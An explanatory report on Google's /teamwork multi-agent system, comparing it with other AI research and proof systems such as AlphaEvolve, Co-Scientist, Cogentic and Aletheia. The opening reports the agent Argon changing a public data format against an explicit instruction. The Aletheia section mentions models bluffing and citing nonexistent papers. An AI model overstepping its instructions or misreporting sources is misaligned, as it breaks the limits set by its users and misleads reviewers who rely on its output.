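In the first run, Argon spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before changing any of ADK's code, and it found real causes of delay. But it subtly changed a public data format, despite the instruction to leave the public interface alone, and it missed some unusual cases in its own copying code.

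For the second run, the ADK team put its guidelines in the project. Argon read 12 guideline files and then measured ADK's speed in four situations, including a 200-step conversation and an app in which 20 subagents passed tasks to each other. Three minutes before it finished, it found a bug in a cache it had written and ran all the tests again. The second run was clearly better, but it had guidelines, /goal and much more time, so it's impossible to tell which of these helped most.

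Argon proposed six optimisations across 32 files. The human reviewers accepted two, and both shipped.

One changed how ADK reads old conversations. ADK used to copy a whole conversation and then discard the parts nobody had asked for. An app that listed 100 conversations with 200 events each would copy 20,000 events just to show the list. The new code discards those parts before copying, and it also copies faster. In long sessions, this cut the preparation time before a request to the model by about 40%.

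The other stopped ADK from loading tools for audio, video and web servers when a program only needed a simple text agent. This made ADK start 21% faster. An app that uses audio still has to load those tools, but it can do so later.

Reviewers rejected the other four proposals, even though Argon had run nearly 17,000 tests and had the team's own guidelines. Tests can show that a change doesn't break the behavior they cover, but maintainers also have to judge whether the extra speed is worth the extra code. For example, a cache can save a few milliseconds but cause bugs for years because it sometimes returns old data.

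One accepted proposal in three is a reasonable result for an unattended overnight run, as long as reviewing the other two takes less work than the accepted one saves. Weale and colleagues were working on Google's own project, where Google staff could review the proposals. Projects that rely on volunteers have less time for this. Google's August summary lists the changes that Eigen and ParlayHash accepted, but not how many proposals their maintainers reviewed and rejected.

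## When do many agents do better than one?

A team of agents tends to beat a single agent on the same budget when the job divides into parts that hardly affect each other. Many agents can also help when a strict check can pick out one success among many attempts. A team usually does worse when each step depends on the last. The best evidence for this comes from other systems, because Google does not appear to have published a test comparing a /teamwork team with a single agent on the same budget.

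Equal budgets matter because a team usually makes far more model calls than one agent, and the extra computation alone may explain any better results.

### Splitting a job under a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The researchers, from Google and MIT, gave every design the same tools and prompts, and about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

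In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers together without comparing them. In a centralised team, which is the closest to /teamwork, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. The table shows how each changed the success rate, relative to one agent:

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
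|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The other two designs let agents talk to each other directly, one with an orchestrator and one without. Both also did well on finance and badly on Minecraft.

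A question about a merger is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulators' statements, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. None needs the others' results until the end.

A single agent crafts a diorite wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks in the grid. The centralised team split this task among three agents, and only the third did anything useful. The first was assigned to look up the recipe, and the second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

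With a fixed token budget, this takes tokens away from the work itself. A single agent took about seven turns per task on average, so it could spend roughly 670 tokens per turn. The centralised team took about 28 turns, which left roughly 170 tokens for each.

Kim and colleagues also calculated that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents start to hurt performance once one agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked in bug fixing and terminal work. But the calculation uses an estimated effect of team size that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One agent also did almost equally well on the finance and terminal tasks, yet the centralised team did 81% better than one agent on finance and 19% worse on terminal tasks. Whether the work can be divided among agents seems a better guide than the 45% threshold.

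These results can't be applied directly to /teamwork. A job of 4,800 tokens fits easily in one context window, so the study never tested a team's main advantage on very large projects. The models are also more than a year old, and the bug-fixing and terminal results come from only 20 tasks per combination, too few for a 3% difference to mean much.

Adding more agents did not keep improving results. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Users pay for the whole team's tokens, so this does not make eight the best size for them.

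### Successive rounds and /boost

Tightly coupled code is more like the Minecraft tasks than the financial ones. Suppose a program has four parts that all depend on each other, and four agents write them at the same time. There are six pairs, and if each has an independent 10% chance of not fitting together, the chance that all six fit is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With eight parts there are 28 pairs, and the chance falls to about 5%.

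An agent that writes the parts in order can read the earlier ones before it starts the next, so it doesn't have to guess what another agent is writing. This is probably why Google found in its past runs that successive rounds of writing and revising worked better for such code than splitting it among parallel agents.

/boost applies the finding to everyday programming. KIberblick describes it as a loop of solving and checking. Google's documentation recommends it for difficult bugs, algorithms, reorganising code and race conditions (faults that depend on the order in which events happen).

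For example, suppose a bank account holds $100, and two withdrawals of $30 and $50 arrive together. Both read the balance as $100. One writes back $70 and the other $50, so the account ends up with $70 or $50 instead of $20. A programmer can fix this with a lock, which makes the second withdrawal wait until the first is finished.

Suppose two agents work on this program in parallel. One makes withdrawals lock the account and then the transaction log, while the other makes refunds lock them in the opposite order. Each change works when tested alone, but a withdrawal and a refund that arrive together can each take one lock and wait forever for the other. A single agent that made and tested the first change before starting the second could have used the same order for both.

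/boost itself uses multiple agents, though. The September documentation describes it as a system of "multi-agent reasoning loops" with three phases: choosing a strategy, parallel execution and verification, and combining the results. This could be consistent with Google's finding if the parallel agents attempt or check the same change rather than each writing a different part. Another possibility is that the documentation describes an older version.

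The finding is hard to judge because KIberblick gives no figures for it, and a review of past runs is weaker evidence than an experiment. For example, if Google's system tended to split larger projects and handle smaller ones in successive rounds, successive rounds would look better even if splitting did no harm.

### Many attempts at one proof

Independent teams did badly on four of the six task sets that Kim and colleagues used, but very well in a Google DeepMind project on mathematical proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a harness in which agents write proofs in Lean. Its full version tried 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and solved nine.

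In the basic version, each agent edits a proof, gets Lean's error messages and tries again. At the end of a session it writes what it has learned into the file, and the next session starts from there. The agents never see each other's work. As soon as one finds a complete proof, the others stop.

In the full version, agents can also call AlphaProof, an older DeepMind program that tries to prove or disprove small steps, and they share a collection of unfinished proofs. Lean can't determine which unfinished proof is the most promising, so a cheaper model ranks them, seven at a time, and the system turns the rankings into scores like chess ratings. Agents mostly continue from high-scoring proofs.

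After the full version had solved the nine problems, the researchers ran four versions on them:

| Version | Can call AlphaProof | Agents share unfinished proofs | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | 100, with one agent each |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No | 100, with one agent each |
| Basic with sharing | No | Yes | 10, with ten agents each |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 10, with ten agents each |

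The basic version also solved all nine problems. On two of the harder ones, numbers 125 and 138, the full version was two to five times cheaper per proof. On the others, it cost about twice as much per proof as the basic version.

Problem 125 uses two lists of numbers. The first contains the numbers written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the second contains those written with only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Adding a number from each list gives many of the small whole numbers. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. They don't, because however small a share one picks, the sums fall below it for some N.

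Sharing results can help agents with a hard proof. Suppose a proof needs three difficult lemmas, and each agent has a 20% chance of finding each one. An agent working alone finds all three only 0.8% of the time, so ten agents working separately have about an 8% chance of producing a proof. If the ten share their lemmas, they have about an 89% chance of finding any given lemma and about a 71% chance of finding all three.

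If the proof has only one difficult lemma, ten agents have an 89% chance with or without ranking and sharing, so the effort spent on them is wasted. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus shares lemmas by storing each small step that AlphaProof has settled and reusing the result when another agent needs the same step.

The choice of problems favours the full version, because the researchers used only the nine that it had already solved. The test therefore couldn't show whether the basic version would solve any that the full one had missed. It compares agents that share their work with agents that don't, and it doesn't show that a single agent is enough, since the basic version could draw on 100 attempts.

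The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic version solved all nine problems, but with two smaller Gemini models it solved none, even with 100 attempts per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full version's advantage to shrink as models improve.

Much of the contrast with the study by Kim and colleagues comes from Lean, which rejects failed attempts. The independent teams in that study had no such check, so one agent's wrong answer went into the final result along with the right ones. On average, they succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for one agent.

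### Building on shared solutions

Agents can also share work without an orchestrator. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a leaderboard with the best ones, and a discussion board. By May 2026, two months after the launch, agents had set new records on 11 of the 15 problems. Some improvements were tiny, such as one in the seventh decimal place.

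A more substantial one was on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. In three dimensions, the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the answer, but any valid arrangement gives a lower bound. The best known bound was 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, raised it to 593.

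On EinsteinArena, the agents started with arrangements of 594 overlapping spheres and gradually reduced the overlap. An agent called alpha_omega_agents posted a much better arrangement, and another, KawaiiCorgi, continued from it. KawaiiCorgi replaced the official score with a formula that was easier to optimise, which reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

Even an overlap that small makes an arrangement invalid. But KawaiiCorgi found that most of the inner products between the spheres' positions were almost exactly whole numbers. It rounded them and got an exact arrangement of 594 spheres with no overlap.

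Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this solution, and the same method reached 600 spheres fairly easily. The arrangements from 594 to 600 had 496 spheres in common, and this pattern led to a different construction with 604. The open collaboration added one sphere to the record, and the follow-up that the researchers directed added ten.

Agents need little coordination in this setting because each can download the best arrangement and improve it without exchanging messages. A computer can easily check 604 spheres by comparing all 182,106 pairs, and the score also shows whether an invalid arrangement is getting closer to a valid one. Most software projects have no such score for unfinished work.

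The history shows that agents used each other's ideas, but not that they needed to. One agent with the same total computing time might have found the same arrangement. The site also doesn't ask who operates an agent, so it is hard to know how much the owners helped.

### What a fair test of /teamwork would measure

On TCS-Bench, the harness behind Long Proof did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, but it also called the model many more times. The published results for /teamwork therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra calls.

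A fair test would give the same model, tools, checks and number of tokens to three designs:

- one agent that works for as long as the budget lasts and keeps notes in files
- many agents that work separately, with an outside check choosing among their results
- a /teamwork team

If the separate agents did better than the single agent, the gain would come from having many attempts. Any further gain by the team would come from how it is organised, with an Orchestrator, critics and shared files. Comparing only the team with the single agent would not show how much each of these two effects contributed.

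To compare designs and reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 tasks for each design, or somewhat fewer if they tested every design on the same tasks. TCS-Bench, which has 300 tasks, might be large enough for proofs. For software, the tasks should include some that divide cleanly and some that don't, because an average over both could hide a large gain on one kind and a large loss on the other.

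The test should also record how long each design takes. The operating-system run in May made 15,314 calls to the model. If each call took a minute, one agent working through them one at a time would need almost 11 days, while 20 agents working in parallel could finish in about 13 hours if the work divided evenly. For a user with a deadline, a team could be worth using even if its results were no better than a single agent's.

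## How does /teamwork differ from AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist and Google's other research systems?

AlphaEvolve and Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) look for a single program that scores as well as possible on a test. Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to try in the laboratory. /teamwork takes on a whole project, such as a long proof or a large piece of software, and uses whatever checks suit the project. Google also has several theorem-proving systems that are apparently separate from /teamwork, though their results are easy to mistake for /teamwork's.

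### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, however poor, and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve then improves the first program by a process loosely modelled on evolution:

```
store = the user's program and its score
repeat for many rounds
    parent   = a program from the store, usually a high-scoring one
    examples = a few other programs from the store
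    child    = the model's rewrite of the parent, after reading the examples
    score    = the result of running the child on the user's test
    if the child works, add it to the store with its score
return the program with the best score
```

Suppose a program chooses the order in which a delivery van visits 50 shops, and a shorter route scores better. The user's program visits the shops in alphabetical order, which takes 900 km. One rewrite always picks the nearest remaining shop and produces a 410 km route. Another starts with the alphabetical order, swaps two shops whenever that shortens the route, and ends up with 440 km. AlphaEvolve can keep both rewrites, even though the second is worse. A later rewrite might then combine them by starting with the nearest-shop route and improving it with swaps, which could shorten it to 360 km. If AlphaEvolve had kept only the best program, it would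 have discarded the one that used swaps.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Like Strassen's, the new method works on large matrices cut into blocks, and programmers can apply it again inside each block. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns allows five levels of this, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, or 1 − (48/49)⁵.

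AlphaEvolve is well suited to finding results like this because a program can check and score them in moments. It would have little to guide its search for a proof or an operating system, because a half-finished one has no comparable score.

In May 2026, *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, reported that businesses were using AlphaEvolve in a private preview. The chemical company BASF was using it on its supply chains and the payments company Klarna on its machine-learning models. Google also began giving scientists who registered their interest access to Computational Discovery, a prototype built with AlphaEvolve and ERA.

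### ERA

ERA writes and improves the programs that scientists use to analyse data and make predictions. Matias (2026) explains in *A New Era of Discovery* that the user provides a well-defined problem and a scoring system. ERA proposes approaches, writes the code, scores it and works through thousands of variants.

It organises them with tree search. Each program is a point in the tree, and its rewrites branch from it. The search mostly continues from programs with good scores, but this kind of search also returns to neglected branches now and then, in case the leading one cannot improve.

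Google has used ERA to predict hospital admissions for respiratory illnesses and seasonal runoff in California's river basins. *Nature* published the research in May 2026. ERA and AlphaEvolve overlap a good deal, which is presumably why Google could combine them in one tool.

### Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist works on questions that no program can score, such as why a drug helps some patients and not others. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six kinds of agent, with a supervisor that plans their work:

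| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses based on scientific literature and data |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses, so that the search covers different ideas |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the highest-ranked hypotheses |
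| Meta-review | Draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal |

Lin and colleagues suggested similar grouping for Long Proof, to stop popular ideas from crowding out unusual ones.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the formula gives the first an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

If two hypotheses have ratings of 1,300 and 1,200, the higher-rated one should win 64% of the time. If it loses, its rating falls and the other's rises by the same amount. In a common version of the system, that amount is 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, so the new ratings would be 1,280 and 1,220. If it wins, the ratings change by only about 12 points.

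A hypothesis earns a high rating by doing well in debates judged by an AI model, so a persuasive but false hypothesis might rate very highly. Co-Scientist spends most of its computation checking claims against literature and databases, but researchers still need experiments to find out whether a new idea is right.

In Co-Scientist's best-known test, researchers at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered by experiment but not yet published. They had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that turn up in many species of bacteria and help spread resistance to antibiotics, and had found that the pieces travel between species by attaching themselves to the tails of different viruses. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first.

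Comparing two days with ten years overstates the system's achievement, because much of the ten years went into experiments that Co-Scientist did not have to do. The group had also published a paper in 2023 showing that the pieces take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to work out that these viruses infect different species, which is a useful step but much smaller than solving the whole problem.

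*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) describes a newer project that connected Co-Scientist more directly to a laboratory, using a semi-automated reactor that builds thin solids from gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that had important structural similarities to MXenes, though this similarity alone would not prove that it was one.

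In May 2026, Google began offering Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Organisations including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories were previewing a separate version.

### Choosing between them

The access described here for the first three systems is as of May 2026:

| | AlphaEvolve | ERA | Co-Scientist | /teamwork |
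|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A program and a way to score it | A defined problem and a way to score solutions | A research goal | A goal, which becomes a written brief |
| What it searches | Versions of a program | Versions of a scientific program | Hypotheses | Plans and solutions for a whole project |
| What checks the work | The score | The score | AI reviewers and debates, then experiments | Outside checks such as tests or Lean, and AI reviewers |
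| Output | The best-scoring program | The best-scoring program | A research proposal with ranked hypotheses | A finished program, proof or analysis |
| Human role | Designs the score and decides whether to use the result | Defines the problem and interprets the result | Chooses hypotheses and tests them | Approves the brief and judges the result |
| Access | Private preview for businesses, Google Labs prototype | Google Labs prototype | Google Labs tool, private preview for organisations | Paying Antigravity users |

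Suppose the river group from the earlier example now wants to forecast the water level at each gauge a day ahead. ERA suits this problem best because the group needs one program and can score any candidate by its average error in centimetres over years of data withheld from the program. If scoring a candidate takes 30 seconds, one computer can test 5,000 of them in about 42 hours, and 50 computers can do so in less than an hour.

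The group should keep one year of data out of the search altogether, to see how much of the best program's score was luck.

AlphaEvolve could probably do nearly as well, especially if the group already had a forecasting program to improve. /teamwork could also write one, but its planners and critics would use a lot of tokens discussing a program that can be judged by a single number. The planners and critics would be more useful if the group wanted a complete flood-warning service that collected new readings, made the forecasts, ran a website and sent text messages. No single score would cover all these parts, and a team could give each one to a different Worker.

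Co-Scientist might help if the forecasts kept failing at one gauge every dry summer and nobody knew why. It could suggest that farms upstream were pumping water out of the river or that weeds were slowing the flow, but someone would have to go to the river to check.

### Google's other proof systems

雷峰网's headline lists the proof of Hadwiger's conjecture alongside /teamwork's results in chemistry and software, though Google has not called it a standard /teamwork run. Google had several proof systems in use by late 2026, and only Long Proof is known to be part of /teamwork:

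| System | Some of its results | Known link to /teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Long Proof | Five theorems in computer science, under its earlier name Stellar Colosseum | One of its patterns |
| Unnamed experimental harness | Hadwiger's conjecture in three dimensions | A technical connection to Long Proof, according to 雷峰网 |
| Cogentic | Six papers in November, a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December | None reported |
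| Aletheia and Aletheia2 | Four Erdős problems, a new bound in number theory | None reported |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Nine Erdős problems | None reported |

Anyone who pays for Antigravity because of these results can run /teamwork, but Google has apparently not released Cogentic or Aletheia2, and the December result used an internal version of Gemini 4.

#### Aletheia

Aletheia is the Google DeepMind system that got most of its answers wrong when it tried 700 open Erdős problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three subagents. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier looks for mistakes and a Reviser corrects them. They repeat this until the Verifier approves the solution or they reach a set number of attempts. The subagents write in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean, and use Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that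 can explore several ideas at once.

The Verifier exists because a model often notices flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest this may happen because training encourages the model to guess or bluff, or because its own long reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Either explanation would be a reason for /teamwork to separate its Workers from its Critics, even when they run on the same model.

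Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it offered solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. Given 100 such exercises, it might offer a mathematician 60 solutions, about 11 of them wrong. If it also answered the other 40 and got them all wrong, the mathematician would get 51 wrong solutions instead of 11.

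Web access also changed the model's mistakes. Without it, the model sometimes cited papers that did not exist. After training with search tools, it mostly cited real papers but could still credit them with theorems they did not contain. These errors are harder to catch because a reader has to open the paper, not just look up its title.

Aletheia solved four open Erdős questions without human help, though Feng and colleagues found most of the solutions fairly elementary. Another question, listed as open since 1980, turned out to be almost the same as a problem in a 2012 exam for Chinese school students. Aletheia's more substantial work was a way to calculate certain constants in arithmetic geometry, using methods from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had left the question open.

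#### Cogentic

Google Research and Google DeepMind built Cogentic together. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes a scheduler that divides a problem into several lines of attack and gives them to independent provers. Some reviewers read each draft separately, while others compare all the drafts from a round to find shared mistakes. The reviewers must treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until they have good evidence otherwise.

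This resembles Long Proof, but differs in two ways that address weaknesses in that method. Cogentic compares drafts side by side, which may expose an error that several provers have made independently. It also keeps a ledger of lemmas, including correct ones from rejected drafts, and checks each lemma again before adding it. Lin and colleagues describe no such check for Long Proof's shared store.

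Cogentic's scheduler can assign more provers to a neglected approach, but it is not allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach because it looks promising. This should stop one agent's early hunch from steering all the others, although it may also mean spending more time on approaches that an expert would drop immediately.

On November 25, Google Research posted six papers, totaling 274 pages, by the AI system Cogentic. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that the system worked from the problem statements without help from human mathematicians.

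Two of the papers are about factoring, which means splitting a large number into primes. Programmers already had a fast method, the number field sieve, but its estimated running time depended on unproved assumptions. The best fully proved bound for a method that uses random choices dated from 1992. Cogentic proved a bound of the same general form as the estimate for the sieve:

exp(c × (log N)^(1/3) × (log log N)^(2/3)),

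where N is the number to factor and c is a constant. For the sieve, c is about 1.92. It is much larger for Cogentic's method, which makes the method useless in practice, because even doubling c squares the number of steps. For a number with 2,048 bits, a common size in encryption, doubling the sieve's constant would raise the formula's value from about 10³⁵ to 10⁷⁰. The second paper gives a slower-growing bound than any known before for factoring without random choices, where the old methods could take exponential time.

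Another paper is about two-player games. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one exactly can take far too long, so researchers look for fast methods that come close. If the best possible prize is $100, earlier methods could leave a player able to gain slightly more than $33 by switching strategies. Cogentic's method reduces this to $20.

The remaining papers deal with discrete logarithms in certain number systems, the log-rank conjecture in communication theory and a 1964 conjecture about reconstructing graphs. The log-rank improvement was very small, but it got past a barrier that had stood for more than ten years.

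#### The Cohen–Lenstra result

On December 2, Google DeepMind posted two more papers, these with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. They are about number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors into primes only as 2 × 3. If the system also includes √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be split further.

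Each such system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The group's 5-torsion part consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity, and its size is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that this size averages exactly 2 for the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. If 1 and 5 were the only sizes, a quarter of the systems would need a 5-torsion part of size 5 to give that average.

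Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even shown that the average stays below a fixed limit. 新智元 reports that Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it stays below a fixed limit, and finally that it is 2.

The main idea is easiest to see if the group operation is written as addition. An element x then belongs to the 5-torsion part if 5x = 0. Cogentic introduced a second element, y, and replaced this condition with two:

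2x = y and 2y = −x.

The new conditions are x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0. Substituting y = 2x from the first into the second gives 5x = 0. Each new condition involves only three terms, which brings the problem closer to the case of 3. The counting was still much harder than in that case, and Cogentic needed methods from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the discovery to Cogentic under Pagano's guidance. According to 新智元, Cogentic had completed the proof before Pagano understood enough of it to see the central idea. Pagano then turned that idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents. Using this method, Cogentic proved that a positive proportion of class groups have a size divisible by 3, and Aletheia2 improved a bound for 7. Aletheia2 also helped Pagano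 understand Cogentic's long arguments.

So the mathematician contributed most after the first proof, by seeing what else it could be used for. Cogentic also wrote Lean versions of the main theorems in both papers, and they passed the check.

#### Hadwiger's conjecture in three dimensions

The Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger posed his covering problem in 1957 in a journal column about unsolved problems (Lenz, 2026, *Googles KI Gemini beweist eine 69 Jahre alte Vermutung der Geometrie*). He conjectured that eight smaller, unrotated copies of a convex solid are always enough to cover it. The best proven upper bound was 16 copies from 1999 and fell to 14 in 2023.

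Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026), in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*, credit the proof to an experimental harness running on Gemini 4 Carbon, with "minimal human steering" from Aiger and Žužić. Another harness on the same model wrote the 13,725 lines of Lean, 18 of which state the theorem.

The number cannot be lower than eight because a cube needs that many. A smaller cube in the same orientation can contain at most one of the original's eight corners. Eight cubes two-thirds as wide, one in each corner, cover the original.

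For other solids, the proof uses an equivalent problem about light. A direction lights a point on the surface if a line from the point in that direction enters the solid's interior. Eight smaller copies can cover a solid exactly when eight directions can light its whole surface.

The first two directions are opposites, such as up and down. On an upright egg, a line going up from any point on the lower part enters the egg, as does a line going down from any point on the upper part. This leaves only the curve around the widest part, where a vertical line touches the egg without entering it. With a lamp far overhead, this curve would mark the edge of the egg's shadow. The remaining six directions are left to light this curve.

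The proof uses a measure of length that depends on the solid. In every direction, the longest straight line that fits inside the solid has length 2, so if an egg is twice as tall as it is wide, a vertical centimetre counts for half as much as a horizontal one. Under this measure, any piece of the curve shorter than 2 fits inside a smaller copy of the solid, and a single direction can light the whole piece.

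To prove this, Aiger and colleagues consider where the smaller copy could go. Each point on the piece of curve rules out some positions, and the proof has to find one that works for every point. Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, reduces this to checking four points at a time. Four points in order along the curve are joined by three straight jumps, whose total length is also less than 2, and this is short enough for a position to exist. (雷峰网 describes a version of this step that does without Helly's theorem.)

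Six pieces shorter than 2 can cover any curve shorter than 12, so the proof needs a pair of opposite directions whose shadow curve is shorter than 12. It first stretches the solid into a convenient shape, which doesn't change how many copies the solid needs. It then shows that the average length of the curve over all directions is less than 12, unless the solid is a parallelepiped (a cube or a slanted or stretched version of one). At least one direction must therefore give a curve shorter than 12. Eight directions are then enough, two for most of the surface and six for the curve.

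For a ball, the curve is a circle of length 2π, or about 6.3, well below the limit of 12. A cube reaches that limit exactly, because its outline from almost any direction consists of six edges of length 2. Parallelepipeds therefore need separate treatment, but the eight copies two-thirds as large already cover them.

The averaging works on solids with flat faces, so for a curved solid the proof uses a series of flat-faced ones that fit around it more and more closely. It transfers only the limit on the length of the curve from these to the original solid, then covers that solid directly. Covering each flat-faced solid with eight copies would not prove that eight cover the curved one, because the required number can jump at the end of such a series. For example, smooth solids need only four copies, but a series of them can get arbitrarily close to a cube, which needs eight.

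Almost all of these ingredients were already known, some for more than half a century. The harness combined them so that the limit of 12 from the averaging exactly matches the combined length of the six pieces, each of length 2. This approach does not work in four dimensions, because the shadow's edge is then a surface instead of a curve and can't be divided into short lengths.

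## What does a run need from its user in expertise, money and access?

Anyone with a suitable Antigravity plan can start a /teamwork run by describing a goal. To get a useful result, Google's researchers have usually also needed an expert who could choose the problem and judge the answer. A large run can cost several times as much as a month's subscription.

### What people contributed

Google Research describes its November results as collaborations with human experts, which says little about who did what. Accounts of individual projects, some of which used related harnesses instead of /teamwork itself, show large differences:

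| Project | What people did |
|---|---|
| Four of the five computer-science theorems | Verified and edited the agents' proofs |
| Coresets | Also worked on part of the proof |
| Boolean function conjecture | Supplied the overall strategy of the proof |
| Hadwiger's conjecture in three dimensions | Steered the agents a little |
| Video decoder libgav1 | Gave the agents profiling tools and a speed target |
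| Small operating system | Wrote one prompt |

Choosing the problems probably took more expertise than editing the proofs. Jayaram had proved the previous limit on single-vector embeddings a month before the agents improved it, and Woodruff had co-written the earlier analysis of coresets. Both knew exactly where a gap remained. A user without that knowledge could spend days of computing on a statement that is false or already proved.

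Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. The February case studies by Woodruff and colleagues have 36 authors, all of them people, and according to a note, each is responsible only for the correctness of the sections they wrote. This is sensible because the collection runs from cryptography to the physics of cosmic strings, and few people could check all of it. A user who asks a team of agents for a proof outside their own field has the same difficulty checking the work, but has no co-author to check it for them.

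Software projects need this kind of knowledge too. Flutter's *Architects, testers, and coders* is a developer's account of building a team in Antigravity, without /teamwork, to translate a Python library into Dart. The developer wrote rules for four roles but had to stop halfway and rewrite some of them because the coordinating agent kept confusing temporary placeholder code with test tools meant to be permanent. The agents also wrote "foreign-accented" Dart that imitated Python's looser handling of data types.

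/teamwork has ready-made roles, so users don't have to write them. But they would still need to know Dart to notice unidiomatic Dart code, because such code can pass its tests. The Flutter developer knew Dart well and still could not vouch for all of the finished code, although it worked when tested.

### Working with a model on a research problem

Woodruff and colleagues found that a model rarely solves a deep open problem in one attempt. They recommend that the researcher work through the problem in conversation with the model, dividing it into small parts and correcting specific mistakes. One of their successes, a conjecture about Steiner trees, is a simple example of how to combine these techniques.

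A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. If three towns are 1 km from each other, two straight roads can connect them with a total length of 2 km. Three roads meeting at a central junction total only 1.73 km. The conjecture was that, for sets of points built from graphs, rearranging the points into a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart, never makes the Steiner tree longer.

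A researcher following the recommendations would first give the model the relevant paper and ask it to explain the conjecture, to check whether it had understood. The researcher might then ask for a small case, such as three towns separated by distances of 1, 1 and 1.41 km. The shortest network connecting them is 1.93 km long. Moving the towns so that all three distances are 1 km shortens it to 1.73 km, as the conjecture predicts.

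One case doesn't prove a general result, so the researcher would ask for a reason and for theorems from other fields that might provide it. Woodruff and colleagues consider finding such theorems a particular strength of models, which are trained on a much wider range of work than any one person has read. Here Gemini identified that the rearrangement never moves two points farther apart, and connected this with the Kirszbraun extension theorem. The theorem guarantees that a rearrangement of some points that increases no distance between them can be extended to all of space with the same property.

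This settles the conjecture. In the example, the extension also assigns new positions to the old junction and every point along the old roads. The roads may bend, but none gets longer, and together they still connect the towns. The shortest network after the move therefore can't be longer than the shortest network before it.

The researcher should then look up the theorem in an outside source and check that its conditions hold. This theorem applies to ordinary straight-line distance and can fail for other ways of measuring distance. A model that applied the theorem without its condition could produce a convincing false proof.

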